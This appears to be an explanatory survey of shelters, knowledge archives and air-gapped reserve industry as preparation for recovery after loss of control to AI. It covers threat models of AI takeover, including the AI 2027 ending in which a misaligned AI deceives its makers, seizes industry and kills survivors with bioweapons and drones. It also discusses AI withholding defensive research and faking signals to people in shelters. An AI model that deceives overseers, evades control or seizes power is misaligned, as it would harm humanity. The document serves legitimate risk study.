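# Shelters, knowledge archives and reserve industry as preparation for recovery after loss of control to AI

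## What recovery preparedness is and when it could matter

Recovery preparedness, as applied to artificial intelligence, means preparing for the case where prevention fails and humans lose control of advanced AI systems, so that some people survive with enough knowledge and equipment to rebuild. Writers on nuclear war, pandemics and asteroid impacts proposed shelters and stockpiles long before people worried about AI, and nearly all the evidence comes from those fields. Unlike a nuclear winter, some AI systems might search for survivors, which would greatly affect how well shelters and stockpiles work.

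### Loss of control

The most widely used definition of loss of control comes from the 2026 International AI Safety Report, a survey of the evidence by a large group of researchers led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. Loss of control happens when at least one general-purpose AI system comes to "operate outside of anyone's control, and regaining control is either extremely costly or impossible". *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) quotes and builds on this definition.

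The second half of that wording excludes ordinary malfunctions, such as a chatbot that misbehaves until an engineer switches it off. It also separates two kinds of case, and Gruetzemacher's whole scheme depends on this distinction. Where regaining control is extremely costly, governments need a plan to contain the AI by cutting it off from the data centres, networks, power, factories and robots it depends on, remove what is left of it before anyone switches those things back on, and only then repair the damage. Where regaining control is impossible, such a plan cannot work, and any useful effort has to come beforehand. These cases do not necessarily involve everyone dying. Gruetzemacher expects them to be locked in indefinitely but to vary in severity, from bad futures to the complete marginalisation of humanity.

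People living through such an event might have no way to tell which kind they were in. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) uses a definition that fits their position better, in which AI systems operate outside human control "with no clear path to regaining control". Under this definition, a path may still exist even if nobody can see it. One school of thought holds that no such path exists for the strongest systems. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) summarises its view that switching on a superintelligence (an AI far more capable than any human) before solving the problem of its goals is irreversible. Preparing for recovery only makes sense if at least some losses of control might be reversible.

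Loss of control does not require a hostile AI. Gruetzemacher separates adversarial cases, where an AI works to undermine human control, from accidental ones, such as many AI systems competing for energy or money faster than people can step in. In *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) define control more broadly, as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them. By this definition, people could lose control of their food supply because AI disrupted it, even if no AI gained control of it. That is too broad for deciding when to open a shelter, but it covers cases where nothing is working against the survivors. In those cases, what planners learned from blackouts and pandemics should carry over fairly well. It is less safe to rely on those lessons with a misaligned AI, one whose goals conflict with what its makers or humanity want, because it may adapt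 to whatever the survivors do.

### The four kinds of preparation

A refuge is meant to keep a group of people alive through a global catastrophe and to help recovery afterwards, while an ordinary bomb shelter is meant only to keep people alive. *Isolated Refuges for Surviving Global Catastrophes* (Baum, Denkenberger and Haqq-Misra, 2015) lists what a good refuge needs: isolation, secrecy, its own food supply, people living in it all the time (since nobody can count on a warning) and enough of them to repopulate the world. Its ideal refuge is completely independent of the Earth's surface, whether underground, under water or in space. The secrecy is meant to protect the refuge from other survivors, and hiding it from an AI with access to satellites would be much harder.

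A recovery archive stores knowledge that survivors can read without the internet, such as how to make clean water, fertiliser or steel. Baum and colleagues would put libraries inside the refuge, next to the seeds and tools. An archive can also be kept without a refuge, in many copies with nobody living beside them.

Reserve industry means tools, plants and stocks that stay off computer networks, so that they still work if networked systems are lost or hostile. The usual method is an air gap, the physical separation of a machine from any outside network. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, similarly call for independent backups, replacement capacity and procedures for working in degraded conditions. They also warn that recovery arrangements may depend on the infrastructure they are supposed to replace. For example, a spare generator may be of little use if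 its controller has to check a licence online.

Preparedness also includes people trained to use these resources. Much practical skill is tacit knowledge, which is learned by working alongside others and is hard to write down. Beckstead (2015), in *How much could refuges help us recover from a global catastrophe?*, quotes the economist Robin Hanson, who argues that modern equipment would serve a very small group badly because machines would soon break and books would describe things that a hundred people cannot do. Hanson would rather populate a refuge with real hunter-gatherers and subsistence farmers, and supply the tools they find useful. Turchin and Green (2017), in *Aquatic refuges for surviving a global catastrophe*, propose the less drastic step of giving the crews of existing nuclear submarines instructions for surviving after a catastrophe and putting books and agricultural seeds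 on board.

### Five outcomes

How much shelters, knowledge archives and reserve industry help depends on how the loss of control ends. Five outcomes, in rough order of severity, cover most of what the literature describes.

The mildest case is a contained incident in which, for example, an AI system spreads to outside servers and engineers remove it after several weeks, at great expense. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025), from Apollo Research, plots 12 scenarios from the literature, using economic impact as a proxy for severity and persistence, and divides them into three degrees: deviation, bounded loss of control and strict loss of control. A contained incident falls short of the strict degree. Refuges and archives would go unused, but staff who still know how to run a hospital or a substation without AI would be useful.

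Humans could also defeat the AI but be left with ruined infrastructure, partly because of their own actions. Gruetzemacher's most severe class of response would shut down power and production to prevent something worse, despite catastrophic collateral damage. Turchin and Denkenberger, in *Classification of Global Solutions for the AI Safety Problem*, consider a cruder method, high-altitude nuclear detonations whose electromagnetic pulses would destroy all unshielded electronics. The pulses would not kill people directly, but electricity and fuel extraction depend on electronics, and industry depends on both, so mass starvation could follow unless society had prepared.

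With most people alive at the start of such a crisis, a refuge would add little to humanity's chance of survival. Archives and reserve industry look much more useful, for a reason that doesn't apply after a nuclear war. Gruetzemacher points out that a contained AI may have left dormant copies of itself on scattered devices, ready to restart when the restrictions lift. Survivors would have to suspect every computer they switched back on, but would have far less reason to suspect equipment that had never been connected to a network.

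In the third outcome, the AI does enormous harm and then fails or stops. Turchin and Green imagine a computer virus with elements of AI that turns the world's robots, self-driving cars and military drones against people. The attack would end once energy and manufacturing capacity ran out, and people in submarines in remote parts of the ocean could outlast it. Turchin and Denkenberger describe a similar outcome called "AI survivors", in which a group lives on and may rebuild to some extent because the AI has halted or left the Earth. This is the most favourable case for a refuge, since the people inside need only wait and can use the archive when they come out. No one knows how long they would have to wait. Turchin and Denkenberger still class the outcome as unacceptable and think it would probably end in extinction. Turchin and Green concede that most AI safety researchers consider a superintelligence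 both more likely and more dangerous than such a virus.

The fourth possibility is an AI that rules the world but ignores the humans who survive in remote places. *Wouldn't AI takeover leave survivors?*, an answer on the educational site AISafety.info, reports an argument from a forecasting tournament that large populations already live in remote and harsh places, and that an AI would have no reason to go after them as long as they posed no threat and did not start rebuilding civilisation. That condition nearly defeats the purpose of recovery preparedness. A refuge might keep people alive for years, but using the archive to rebuild would likely lead the AI to attack them.

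Survivors whom an AI ignores may not stay safe. The AISafety.info answer also argues that an AI's expanding industry could make the planet uninhabitable without any intent to kill. In one scenario from *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the survivors of a war live pleasantly under AI rule until the economy no longer needs them. The AI systems then harvest the biosphere, including people, for materials and fuel.

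Estimates of how many people would survive an AI takeover are all guesses. Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* puts expected deaths at around half of everyone alive if misaligned AIs seize power, and the chance of literal extinction at around 25 percent. These estimates aren't higher mainly because sparing humans would probably delay the AI's industrial expansion by less than a month, so even a very slight motive to keep people alive could be enough. The paper puts the chance of a motive at least that strong at about 85 percent. A reader who accepted the structure of the argument replied with a figure of no more than 10 to 15 percent. Under either estimate, survival in these scenarios depends mostly on the AI's motives, which bunkers would not change.

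The worst case is an AI that hunts survivors. Refuges then help only if they stay hidden or out of reach, and an archive helps only if somebody is left to read it. According to the Redwood Research notes, a less powerful AI may kill a larger share of people, because it cannot be sure of winning or keeping power while they live. So the AI with the strongest reason to hunt survivors could be one whose reach is still limited. Hiding might then work, though the odds would not be good.

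### When a refuge pays off

Beckstead, a philosopher then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, sees a distinctively compelling case for building a refuge only if three conditions are met: a global catastrophe happens, the people in the refuge survive it, and they can then help civilisation recover when people outside could not, or could not without their help.

People tend to overlook the third condition. The ignored survivors of the fourth outcome might meet the first two but not the third, because they would be alive but unable to rebuild. In the ruins of the second outcome, the third condition is also doubtful, because so many people, farms and workshops would remain outside the refuge that recovery might not depend on it.

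Beckstead calls a catastrophe "overkill" if it is too destructive for people in a refuge to survive, and "underkill" if it leaves enough people, resources and skills for the world to recover without a refuge. Earthquakes are underkill because the strength of rock limits them to not much above magnitude 9.6, and the 1960 Chile earthquake, which was about that size, came nowhere near being a global catastrophe. Turchin and Green give an asteroid 100 kilometres across as an example of overkill. Catastrophes between the two are intermediate, and a refuge or an archive could change their outcome.

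Turchin and Green also use asteroids to estimate how wide that middle band is. They assume that a refuge could decide whether humanity survives the impact of an asteroid about 10 kilometres wide. Asteroids of that size are about 30 times rarer than 1-kilometre ones, and 100-kilometre asteroids are 30 times rarer again. On these figures, roughly 97 percent of impacts are underkill, 3 percent intermediate and 0.1 percent overkill. Turchin and Green call this a quick calculation and say that it does not hold for every kind of catastrophe. AI is an exception, because nothing guarantees that small AI disasters vastly outnumber large ones. Turchin and Green class a malicious superintelligence as overkill in every case, and Beckstead puts runaway AI in the same class.

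Sienicki and Sienicki supply a formula that shows where preparedness enters. In simplified notation, the probability of a permanent loss is

P = p(1 − Q) + r

Here p is the probability of a civilisation-scale AI catastrophe, and Q is the probability that humanity, given such a catastrophe, avoids all three permanent endpoints: extinction, irreversible collapse and lasting disempowerment. The last term, r, is the probability of reaching one of those endpoints without such a catastrophe, for instance by gradually handing decisions to machines until nobody can take them back. Prevention lowers p and preparedness raises Q. With invented figures, if p is 10 percent, raising Q from 50 to 60 percent removes one percentage point of risk, the same as cutting p to 8 percent with Q still at 50. Nobody has measured Q, and in the hunting case it may be close to zero whatever anyone builds. Shelters also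 leave r largely unchanged. Beckstead set aside slow changes, such as the rise of a totalitarian regime, for the similar reason that refuges would do little about them.

People disagree about how much of the AI risk falls in the intermediate band, and what to do about that part. Some hold that shelters and archives would not survive a capable hostile AI, and so would fail in the case that worries people most. Others see them as worthwhile insurance against intermediate catastrophes, secondary to prevention, or what Turchin and Green call a "Plan B". Still others, drawing on proposals like Gruetzemacher's for sturdier power, food and medical supplies, think that strengthening ordinary society would do more good than sheltering a small part of it.

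## The view that no refuge would survive a capable hostile AI

The most pessimistic view is that recovery preparedness fails in the case that worries people most, a capable hostile AI, and even writers on refuges concede this. Beckstead groups runaway AI with alien invasion as "very powerful hostile forces" that would probably have little trouble destroying any survivors. Turchin and Green, who want to turn submarines into refuges, conclude the same about a malicious superintelligence. They add that nuclear submarines, as 20th-century technology, offer little defence against the most serious risks, which come from emerging technologies.

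Neither paper argues the point at length. Beckstead gives it two sentences. Turchin and Green mostly note that many specialists regard superintelligence as one of the most serious risks, which is different from claiming that no refuge would survive it. All three were writing mainly about asteroids, pandemics and nuclear war and conceded the point, so the reasoning has to come from writers on AI.

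The best known of those are Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who wrote the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. According to *Book Review*, a review on the forum LessWrong, they mean the title literally, provided that someone builds a superintelligence under roughly present conditions and with roughly current techniques. In *So there's at least a chance of AI keeping us alive?*, an online supplement to the book, they explain that they don't mean it as a certainty. They compare it to shouting "You'll die!" at a friend who is about to drink poison, even though a brilliant doctor might just save the friend. But they think it overwhelmingly likely that a superintelligence would consume the Earth for resources and wipe out humanity in the process.

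Yudkowsky and Soares are no more hopeful about resistance. The book's chapter on it is titled "We'd Lose", and its online companion, *Resources for Chapter 6*, calls trying to counter, contain or keep up with superintelligent AIs "a dicey affair". They want the international community to stop the AI industry, and they compare debating increasingly unlikely ways to survive to "playing philosophical games on the deck of the Titanic".

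### How AI 2027 ends

*AI 2027* (2025), by Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, is the most detailed published story in which an AI kills people in shelters. It is a forecast written as a narrative with two endings. In the "race" ending, a misaligned AI built by an American company wins the government's trust and starts to run factories and weapons programmes. By the end of 2028, AI-run industrial zones in America and China are producing a million robots a month. In 2029 the American AI and its Chinese rival, also misaligned, agree to hand over to a joint successor called Consensus-1.

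The new system spreads factories and solar panels over the prairies and icecaps until the remaining humans are in its way. In mid-2030 it releases a dozen quietly spreading biological weapons in major cities, waits until almost everyone is infected, then triggers them with a chemical spray. Most people die within hours. Drones kill the few survivors, such as "preppers in bunkers, sailors on submarines".

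The bunkers and submarines appear only in that parenthesis. The story does not explain how a drone finds a submarine in deep water, or a bunker that nobody has listed. The result seems plausible because Consensus-1 already controls the world's industry and has no rival. Kokotajlo and colleagues admit that describing the strategy of such systems is like predicting the moves of a much better chess player. The ending illustrates the view well but is not independent evidence for it.

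Kokotajlo and his coauthors have since revised mostly the dates in *AI 2027*. In November 2025 they added a note that 2027 had been their most likely year for artificial general intelligence, and that their median estimates had been somewhat later. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), Lifland and Kokotajlo found that measurable progress had run at about 65 percent of the scenario's pace, a figure they later raised to about 75 percent. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reported that Kokotajlo's median date for AI that a company would rather keep than all its human software engineers had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028.

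By November 2026 the forecasts were close to the original dates again. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, all expect an AI that can replace a company's human AI researchers to arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down. They give a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. Their main reason was that METR, a group that measures AI capabilities, estimated that Anthropic was progressing at about twice its historical rate. They took this to mean that the AI-driven part of the speed-up was five months ahead of the scenario.

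These revisions affect whether anyone could finish a bunker in time, but not whether it would survive. Turchin and Green estimate that a completely new submarine refuge would take 10 to 30 years to plan, fund and build.

### The argument in steps

The case against refuges does not depend on the details of one scenario. It can be set out as three premises and a conclusion:

1. **Motive:** the AI has a reason to remove humans, or to take the land, energy and materials they live on.
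2. **Means:** it has the machines and weapons to do so.
3. **Time:** once it is in control, it has no deadline.
4. **Discovery:** a refuge with even a small, steady yearly chance of being found will therefore be found in the end.

The premise about time is the one that most distinguishes AI from other catastrophes. A study by the research organisation RAND, which belongs to the opposing view, examined how hard it would be for an AI to kill everyone with nuclear weapons, pathogens or climate change. That may be the wrong test, because conquerors rarely need to kill everyone. In 1940, German bombers killed about a thousand people in Rotterdam, and the Netherlands, a country of nine million, surrendered. An AI that won control in a similar way could then kill the rest of the population by any method, and it might have billions of years to do so.

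A shelter usually only has to outlast the worst of a disaster, because dust settles after an asteroid impact and fallout decays after a nuclear war. If an AI has permanent control, it may never be safe for people in a refuge to come out. The AI might not need to search for them, because it could wait for their food to run out. Radius Engineering, an American company whose shelters Beckstead describes, rated them for between six months and five years.

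### Would an AI bother with harmless survivors?

In *But why would the AI kill us?*, Soares gives a security reason for an AI to kill humans: "Why leave clever antagonists at your rear?" People who built one superintelligence could build another, which might be a real rival. A hundred people underground could not build one for generations, but an AI that plans over centuries might still consider them a threat.

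*How to survive in an AGI cataclysm*, an online essay in favour of preparing, disputes this view. It argues that humans could do nothing to stop an AI that had copied itself across the internet and blocked the development of other AIs, but that the AI would not bother to kill them, just as a god does not bother with killing ants. The essay recommends being as harmless as possible, and perhaps buying a good boat, since the ocean would be a low-priority source of atoms. One reader replied that harmlessness is not enough, since people kill a lot of ants. In this reader's view, survivors would have to be useful to the AI, or killing them would have to take more resources than they use.

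That last condition moves the dispute from security to resources. Redwood Research estimates that keeping humans alive would take probably well under a billionth of everything the AIs could eventually use. Yudkowsky doubts that needing so little would save humans. His essay *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight* imagines an AI surrounding the Sun with solar collectors and calculates that leaving a gap for the Earth would reduce its income by about 4.5 ten-billionths. He compares this to Bernard Arnault, who has a fortune of $170 billion but does not give someone $77, which would be the same fraction of his wealth.

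The comparison shows that a misaligned AI would need some reason to spare people even if doing so took few resources, but it leaves open whether the AI would have one. The slight motive in the Redwood Research notes could even come from others, such as aliens the AI might later meet, who would reward it for sparing people. But the notes also list ways such a slight motive could fail. The AI might be impatient, several AIs might be locked in an industrial race, or keeping humans alive might be such a low priority that the AI never gets round to it.

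The same notes put the chance of extinction, given a takeover, at about 15 percent from industrial expansion, 5 percent from the takeover itself and 4 percent from AIs that actively want to kill people. On these guesses, most of the extinction risk comes from industry that could boil the oceans or take the planet apart without any AI hunting for survivors. A well-hidden bunker on Earth would not protect against that. *Wouldn't AI takeover leave survivors?* argues that a nuclear explosion has a limited blast radius and antibodies can limit a pandemic, while an AI's industry might stop growing only when it ran short of matter and energy in the solar system.

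An AI with a slight preference for human survival could also destroy the biosphere and keep people alive in a shelter of its own, in which case their survival would not be due to human preparation.

In *John Clark Levin's Shortform*, Levin questions whether people would sit quietly while factories spread around them. He expects them to fight back, so that a takeover ends either with relatively few deaths or with extinction. If he is right, the small, ignored population that refuge planners hope for is one of the less likely outcomes, because people outside the refuges who resist could give the AI a reason to kill those inside as well.

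So the motive is uncertain where survivors are passive and the AI cares a little, and much stronger once they begin to rebuild.

### Buterin's reply

In *My response to AI 2027* (2025), Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, objects that the scenario gives the leading AI godlike powers while everyone else's defences stay roughly where they are, even though it also has cancer and ageing cured by 2029. He argues that if the strongest AI can cover forests and fields with factories by 2030, the second strongest should be able to fit filters, lamps and sensors in buildings.

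For the biological attack, Buterin roughly estimates that better air could cut transmission by a factor of 4, telling people at once that they are infected could cut it by a factor of 3, and a modest boost to the immune system could cut it by a factor of 1.5. Together these would cut transmission about 18-fold. Buterin gives a range of 10 to 20 and thinks a reduction of that size would stop every existing airborne disease, even measles. But one measles case typically infects 12 to 18 others in a population without immunity, so only the upper end of that range would be enough to stop it. Continuous sequencing of viruses in the environment would also make it hard for a biological weapon to spread worldwide unnoticed.

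Buterin's aim is deterrence, because an AI that already holds a powerful position may not attack if the attack is likely to fail, even partly. He does not claim that humans would win such a war cleanly.

The argument holds only if local authorities that the AI does not control run physical security, the AI cannot hack everyone's defences at once, and it does not control information so completely that nobody tries to defend themselves. Buterin thinks all three conditions are achievable, partly because good bug-finding AI would let programmers remove flaws before releasing their code, and partly because people could use AI systems on their own devices, acting in their interests, to check what they are told.

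Kokotajlo (2025) replies in *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027* that the scenario lacks this loyal AI. In the race ending, humanity never works out how to make AIs loyal to anyone. Academics or small companies might manage it by 2028, but that would be too late, and the leading AI could sabotage them through regulation and distraction. Kokotajlo agrees that a rival company with a friendly superintelligence could foil any particular attack. But he argues that a rival six months behind would probably lose, and that making an AI trustworthy would probably set a company back by more than three months.

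In the same discussion, Abram Demski pointed out that the defensive technology in this world would itself come from AI, and that misaligned systems could fail to produce it or produce poor versions. Tom Davidson replied that holding back might reveal that the AI was misaligned. Staff could ask it for the 50 best defensive projects, ask human experts for their own list, and become suspicious if the AI had missed a great idea. Kokotajlo doubted that staff could ever agree on what the omission proved. Davidson also thought a six-month lag was tolerable because building physical infrastructure takes years.

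Buterin accepts that defence is unrealistic if one actor gets very far ahead, and Kokotajlo accepts that longer timelines leave more room for defence. They still disagree about how concentrated power will be when the most capable systems arrive.

Even if Buterin is right, refuges gain little from the defences he describes. Those defences are meant for cities and whole populations, and they work because many people with working industries could strike back or recover, whereas a hundred people in a bunker would deter nobody. A well-built refuge would already have filtered air, and Buterin concedes that the biological defences do not cover mosquito-sized killer drones, which are a more obvious threat to people underground than biological attack.

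### How much time the AI has

A refuge is certain to be found eventually only if the yearly chance of discovery does not dwindle. If the AI searched less each year, so that the chance started at 10 percent and halved annually, the refuge would have about an 80 percent chance of never being found. That could happen if the AI lost interest or left the Earth. If it kept building, the chance would more likely rise, because excavators and sensors spread over the whole planet would come across shelters even without searching for them.

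Some hostile AIs would also have limited time. The robot virus that Turchin and Green describe stops when its energy and factories give out. An AI that is still fighting humans or other AIs is also short of time, and may need its drones for the war more than for searching the ocean. Kokotajlo now finds such a war more plausible than the ending of *AI 2027*, and wrote in reply to Buterin that whatever really happens will probably be "a lot less... clean". Kokotajlo still thinks that humanity's position would be grim once a deceptive superintelligence had the trust of its makers and the American government. But a refuge might outlast an AI that lost such a war, or one that won but wrecked its own power supply in the process.

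## The view that refuges are insurance for intermediate catastrophes

Supporters of refuges have in mind disasters that kill nearly everyone and then end, after which a few hundred organised people could determine whether humanity recovers. They mostly concede that no shelter would outlast a superintelligence in full control of the world. Their argument therefore applies only to AI catastrophes that similarly end with some survivors.

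### Survivors near the threshold

Robin Hanson (2007), in *Catastrophe, Social Collapse, and Human Extinction*, starts from the severity of past disasters. Deaths from wars and earthquakes roughly follow a power law, in which the chance of an event more severe than s is

P(S > s) = k s^(−α)

Here k is a constant and α measures how quickly large events become rare. For war deaths α is about 0.41, which is so low that most expected deaths come from the largest wars.

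No recorded event has killed nearly everyone, so Hanson had to guess how the curve continues. If people were all about equally able to resist a disaster, there would be a sharp cutoff. An event slightly stronger than one that killed most people would kill everyone, and hardly any event would leave humanity near the borderline, so refuges would be pointless. But people may differ a lot in resistance, because of where they live, what they have stored or how healthy they are. Hanson represents this softer cutoff as

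1/D = 1/S + 1/T

where D is the number of deaths and T is the population beforehand. Near extinction, halving the number of survivors then takes a disaster about twice as strong.

The choice of curve matters enormously. With the sharp cutoff, Hanson's example gives roughly a one in a thousand chance each year of an event that destroys humanity. With the soft one, the yearly chance of an event that kills everyone is below one in three million, and the chance of one that leaves fewer than 100 people is one in 500,000. Halving the number of survivors that humanity needs would cut the rate of fatal events by about a quarter. (Hanson also writes that reducing the number from 1,000 to 10 would cut the rate fiftyfold, but the same curve gives a factor of only six or seven.)

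A refuge makes a few people much harder to kill than the rest, so it helps only if the cutoff is soft or can be made soft. An AI that hunts survivors would make the cutoff sharper, because it would concentrate on whoever was left. An AI that fails or stops is more like an asteroid, in that it would not seek out survivors in remote places.

In *Reducing the Risk of Human Extinction*, Matheny (2007) justifies spending money on such small probabilities by arguing that preventing extinction has the value of all future human lives. In a passage that Beckstead quotes, Matheny wrote that he knew of no self-sufficient, permanently occupied refuge designed for a range of extinction threats. A hundred people might need thousands of years to repopulate the Earth, but Matheny considers that a small setback compared with extinction. Hanson likewise thinks it matters little, on a cosmic scale, whether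 recovery takes one thousand or a hundred thousand years. On this reasoning, keeping people alive matters far more than preserving libraries and machines.

### Disasters nobody foresaw

In *Existential Risks*, the philosopher Karim Jebari (2014) looks for protection against disasters that nobody has foreseen. He borrows two practices from engineers, who expect complex systems to fail in ways they did not predict. One is the safety factor. If calculations show that a bridge can hold 100 tons, engineers might allow only 50 or 10. Humanity's large population and wide distribution already give it a similar margin.

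The other habit is to build several safety barriers, such as the moat and walls of a medieval fortress. Each barrier should be enough on its own to prevent disaster, and the failure of one should not cause the next to fail. Jebari's refuge is a last barrier of this kind. About 150 people, mostly aged 18 to 40, would live underground with provisions for a few decades. They would be chosen at random, like jurors, and serve for about a year at a time. The refuge would always be occupied, because people who arrived after a pandemic began might bring the infection with them.

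Beckstead doubts that the possibility of unforeseen disasters adds much to the case for refuges. Most known disasters are too destructive for refuges to help, not destructive enough for refuges to be needed, or dangerous because of hunger and social collapse, and he expects unknown ones to follow the same pattern.

If the threat is AI, the barriers may also not be independent. A misaligned AI that had deceived its developers and broken into their networks could use the same abilities against a refuge. Jebari would keep the refuge's location a state secret, but an AI could learn it by breaking into a government network where it was stored. He also considers locking the doors automatically after a warning signal, such as a dramatic fall in the global stock index. An AI with access to financial systems might be able to trigger or suppress that signal.

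Baum and colleagues want a refuge to be isolated, secret, accessible and pleasant, with a food supply and a permanent population. They also want its inhabitants to monitor the outside world so that they know when to leave. This may be harder after a loss of control to AI than after an asteroid impact, when the inhabitants could learn a good deal by measuring the temperature and looking at the sky, because an AI might fake a radio message saying that it was safe to come out.

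Drawing on a review of more than 150 documents about what makes places resilient, Jehn (2026) concludes that nowhere is safe against every kind of catastrophe. He also points out that people who want a refuge have to choose a place now, because they probably won't have time to start one once they know what is happening.

A refuge may not have to be remote. The Society for Risk Analysis's *How Will Humans Survive a Global Catastrophe?* (2022) describes a study in which Seth Baum and Vanessa Adams treat China and Western Australia as successful refuges during the first two years of COVID-19. Their example could also apply to a pandemic started by an AI, if the government could still trust the systems it used to control its borders and supply its people.

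### How many people are enough

The minimum viable population is the smallest group likely to persist over generations despite inbreeding and accidents. Refuge supporters usually put it at about 100 people. Hanson cites genetic studies suggesting that groups of about 70 settled both Polynesia and the Americas, and assumes that 100 survivors living close together would be enough. Jebari uses a minimum of 80.

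These figures are less reassuring than they look. The Polynesian estimate came from mitochondrial DNA, which children inherit only from their mothers, so it is a more direct estimate of the number of founding women than of all founders. Groups that died out left no descendants for geneticists to study. The settlers who succeeded already knew how to live off land and sea, unlike most people who might be in a bunker.

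Conservation biologists have a separate guideline, the 50/500 rule. According to *Why populations can’t be saved by a single breeding pair* (2018), a population needs an effective size of at least 50 to avoid losing health and fertility to inbreeding. An effective size of 500 is meant to preserve enough genetic variety for the population to adapt as its environment changes.

Effective size is usually smaller than a headcount. It is the size of an idealised breeding population that would lose genetic variety at the same rate, and that rate is about 1/(2N) per generation, where N is the effective size. At 50, the loss is 1 percent per generation. An uneven sex ratio lowers N, which for M breeding men and F breeding women is roughly

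N = 4MF/(M + F)

A submarine crew of 155 with 15 women would therefore have an effective size of about 54, even if all of them had children. Turchin and Green point out that the rule counts only fertile people, so a community with children and old people needs a larger total.

A newer estimate roughly doubles both numbers. Frankham, Bradshaw and Brook (2014), in *Genetics in conservation management*, found that an effective population size of 50 is inadequate over five generations in the wild. They recommend at least 100 to limit the loss of fitness to 10 percent, and at least 1,000 to keep the ability to evolve indefinitely.

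Jamieson and Allendorf (2012), in *How does the 50/500 rule apply to MVPs?*, argue that the 500 figure concerns long-term evolutionary potential and that people confuse it with a threshold for near-term extinction. A refuge population of 150 would not be doomed merely because it fell below 500 or 1,000. If it grew quickly, it would lose little genetic variety before its effective size was much larger. Corey Bradshaw, one of the researchers behind the newer estimate, writes that "we aren't entirely sure" whether the animal evidence holds for humans, though most species, even in very different groups, seem to follow roughly the same trend.

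Inbreeding may also be the more manageable danger. Turchin and Green cite research finding that first-cousin marriages raised the rate of birth defects to 1.3–1.6 times the usual 3 percent, which a small population could survive. Hanson suggests storing sperm, and Turchin and Green suggest storing sperm, eggs and embryos. But a fire or one bad harvest could kill half of a group of 150, and frozen embryos would not replace the adults who knew how to farm.

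Hanson thinks that humanity might need many thousands of survivors if they were spread across the Earth and unable to reach one another.

### RAND's search for a way to kill everyone

*On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2025), by Vermeer, Lathrop and Moon of RAND, gives some support to the idea that an AI catastrophe could leave survivors. In Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, Vermeer explains that the team began with the hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, then tried to disprove it. They examined three technologies and asked only whether an AI could kill everyone, not whether it would try to.

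The team expected some people to survive the explosions, fallout and nuclear winter even if an AI launched all of the world's more than 12,000 nuclear warheads.

Pathogens were more dangerous. One that killed 99.99 percent of eight billion people would still leave about 800,000 alive, and Vermeer thinks that a few thousand could eventually revive the species. But a combination of pathogens could probably be made almost 100 percent lethal. The main obstacle would then be communities that had isolated themselves, which the AI would have to infect or kill some other way. The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025) quotes the team as saying that they could not tell whether this was a likely extinction risk but "cannot rule out the possibility".

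The third technology was deliberate heating of the planet. A few hundred megatons of greenhouse gases much stronger than carbon dioxide could make the whole Earth uninhabitable, though ordinary carbon emissions would not. The team called this a true extinction threat, although they were unsure how an AI would contribute to it. These gases last for hundreds or thousands of years, so a refuge stocked for a few decades would only delay the deaths of the people inside.

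Vermeer concludes that extinction would be extremely hard to bring about but is not out of the question. An AI would need the goal of extinction, control of key physical systems, the ability to persuade people and avoid detection, and a way to keep running without human maintainers. *Extinction of the human species*, a 2025 review of the academic literature, finds that any route to human extinction, including AI, would require events that have been very improbable historically or have no precedent.

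The reply in the last section, that an AI could take control first and finish killing people later, still applies. The Existential Risk Observatory's *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction* (2025) also objects that a future AI would not be limited to these three methods and could hire people to do physical work instead of waiting for capable robots.

The last of RAND's four requirements matters most to the case for refuges. The team expected the infrastructure that AI now depends on to shut down once a pandemic had killed enough people. An AI that attacked too early would therefore destroy itself and leave survivors, which is the kind of intermediate catastrophe that refuge supporters have in mind. A patient AI would wait until robots could run the power stations, as Consensus-1 does in *AI 2027*. Refuges would therefore mostly help against an AI that was destructive but planned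 badly. Such a system is conceivable, because the ability to cause destruction and the ability to plan need not develop together. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) lists long-term autonomous planning among the abilities that AI would still have to improve greatly before it could cause a loss of control.

Having 800,000 survivors is also less safe than it sounds, because if they were spread evenly, a town of 10,000 would have one living person. Hanson's illustrative curve assumes that only one in fifty people who survive a disaster also survive the social collapse that follows. That would reduce 800,000 to 16,000 people scattered around the world, worryingly close to the "many thousands" that Hanson thinks scattered survivors might need. Both numbers are guesses, and a real pandemic would probably miss some remote communities. Still, a refuge could matter even if the attack did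 not directly cause extinction. RAND's team similarly worried that a much smaller population would be far more vulnerable to the next catastrophe.

### A robot virus that burns itself out

Turchin and Green describe a robot virus that turns machines on people until energy and manufacturing capacity run out. This is the clearest published example of an AI catastrophe that a refuge might help people survive. They set it in a future with billions of internet-connected robots and armies with many drones of every size, and suggest that a military might have developed the virus. Submarines would be safer partly because they spend much of their time disconnected from networks that might carry it.

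Turchin and Green do not estimate how long the attacks would last. Battery-powered drones would stop within hours if nobody recharged them, but robots that could reach working solar panels might last for years.

Whether anyone would need a refuge is less clear. Robots would be most concentrated in rich cities and on military bases, and a farming village with few connected machines might escape the worst of it. The virus could kill very many people and still be underkill in Beckstead's sense. A refuge would be decisive only if the drones could travel far and long enough to reach almost everyone outside.

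### Survivors elsewhere would outnumber those inside

After considering a range of catastrophes, Beckstead concludes that people in refuges would be the sole survivors only in very unusual cases. The two most plausible candidates are an engineered pandemic and bombs designed to spread long-lived radioactive cobalt, but both seem unlikely to kill everyone else. For example, more than 100 largely uncontacted peoples live in places that a pandemic would have trouble reaching.

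Beckstead thinks it extremely likely that more than one person in 10,000, the fraction in RAND's example, would survive a collapse of civilisation. Most houses, farms, mines and grain stores would remain. The food and tools in a refuge would be a tiny part of the total, and far more farmers and hunters would be outside than inside.

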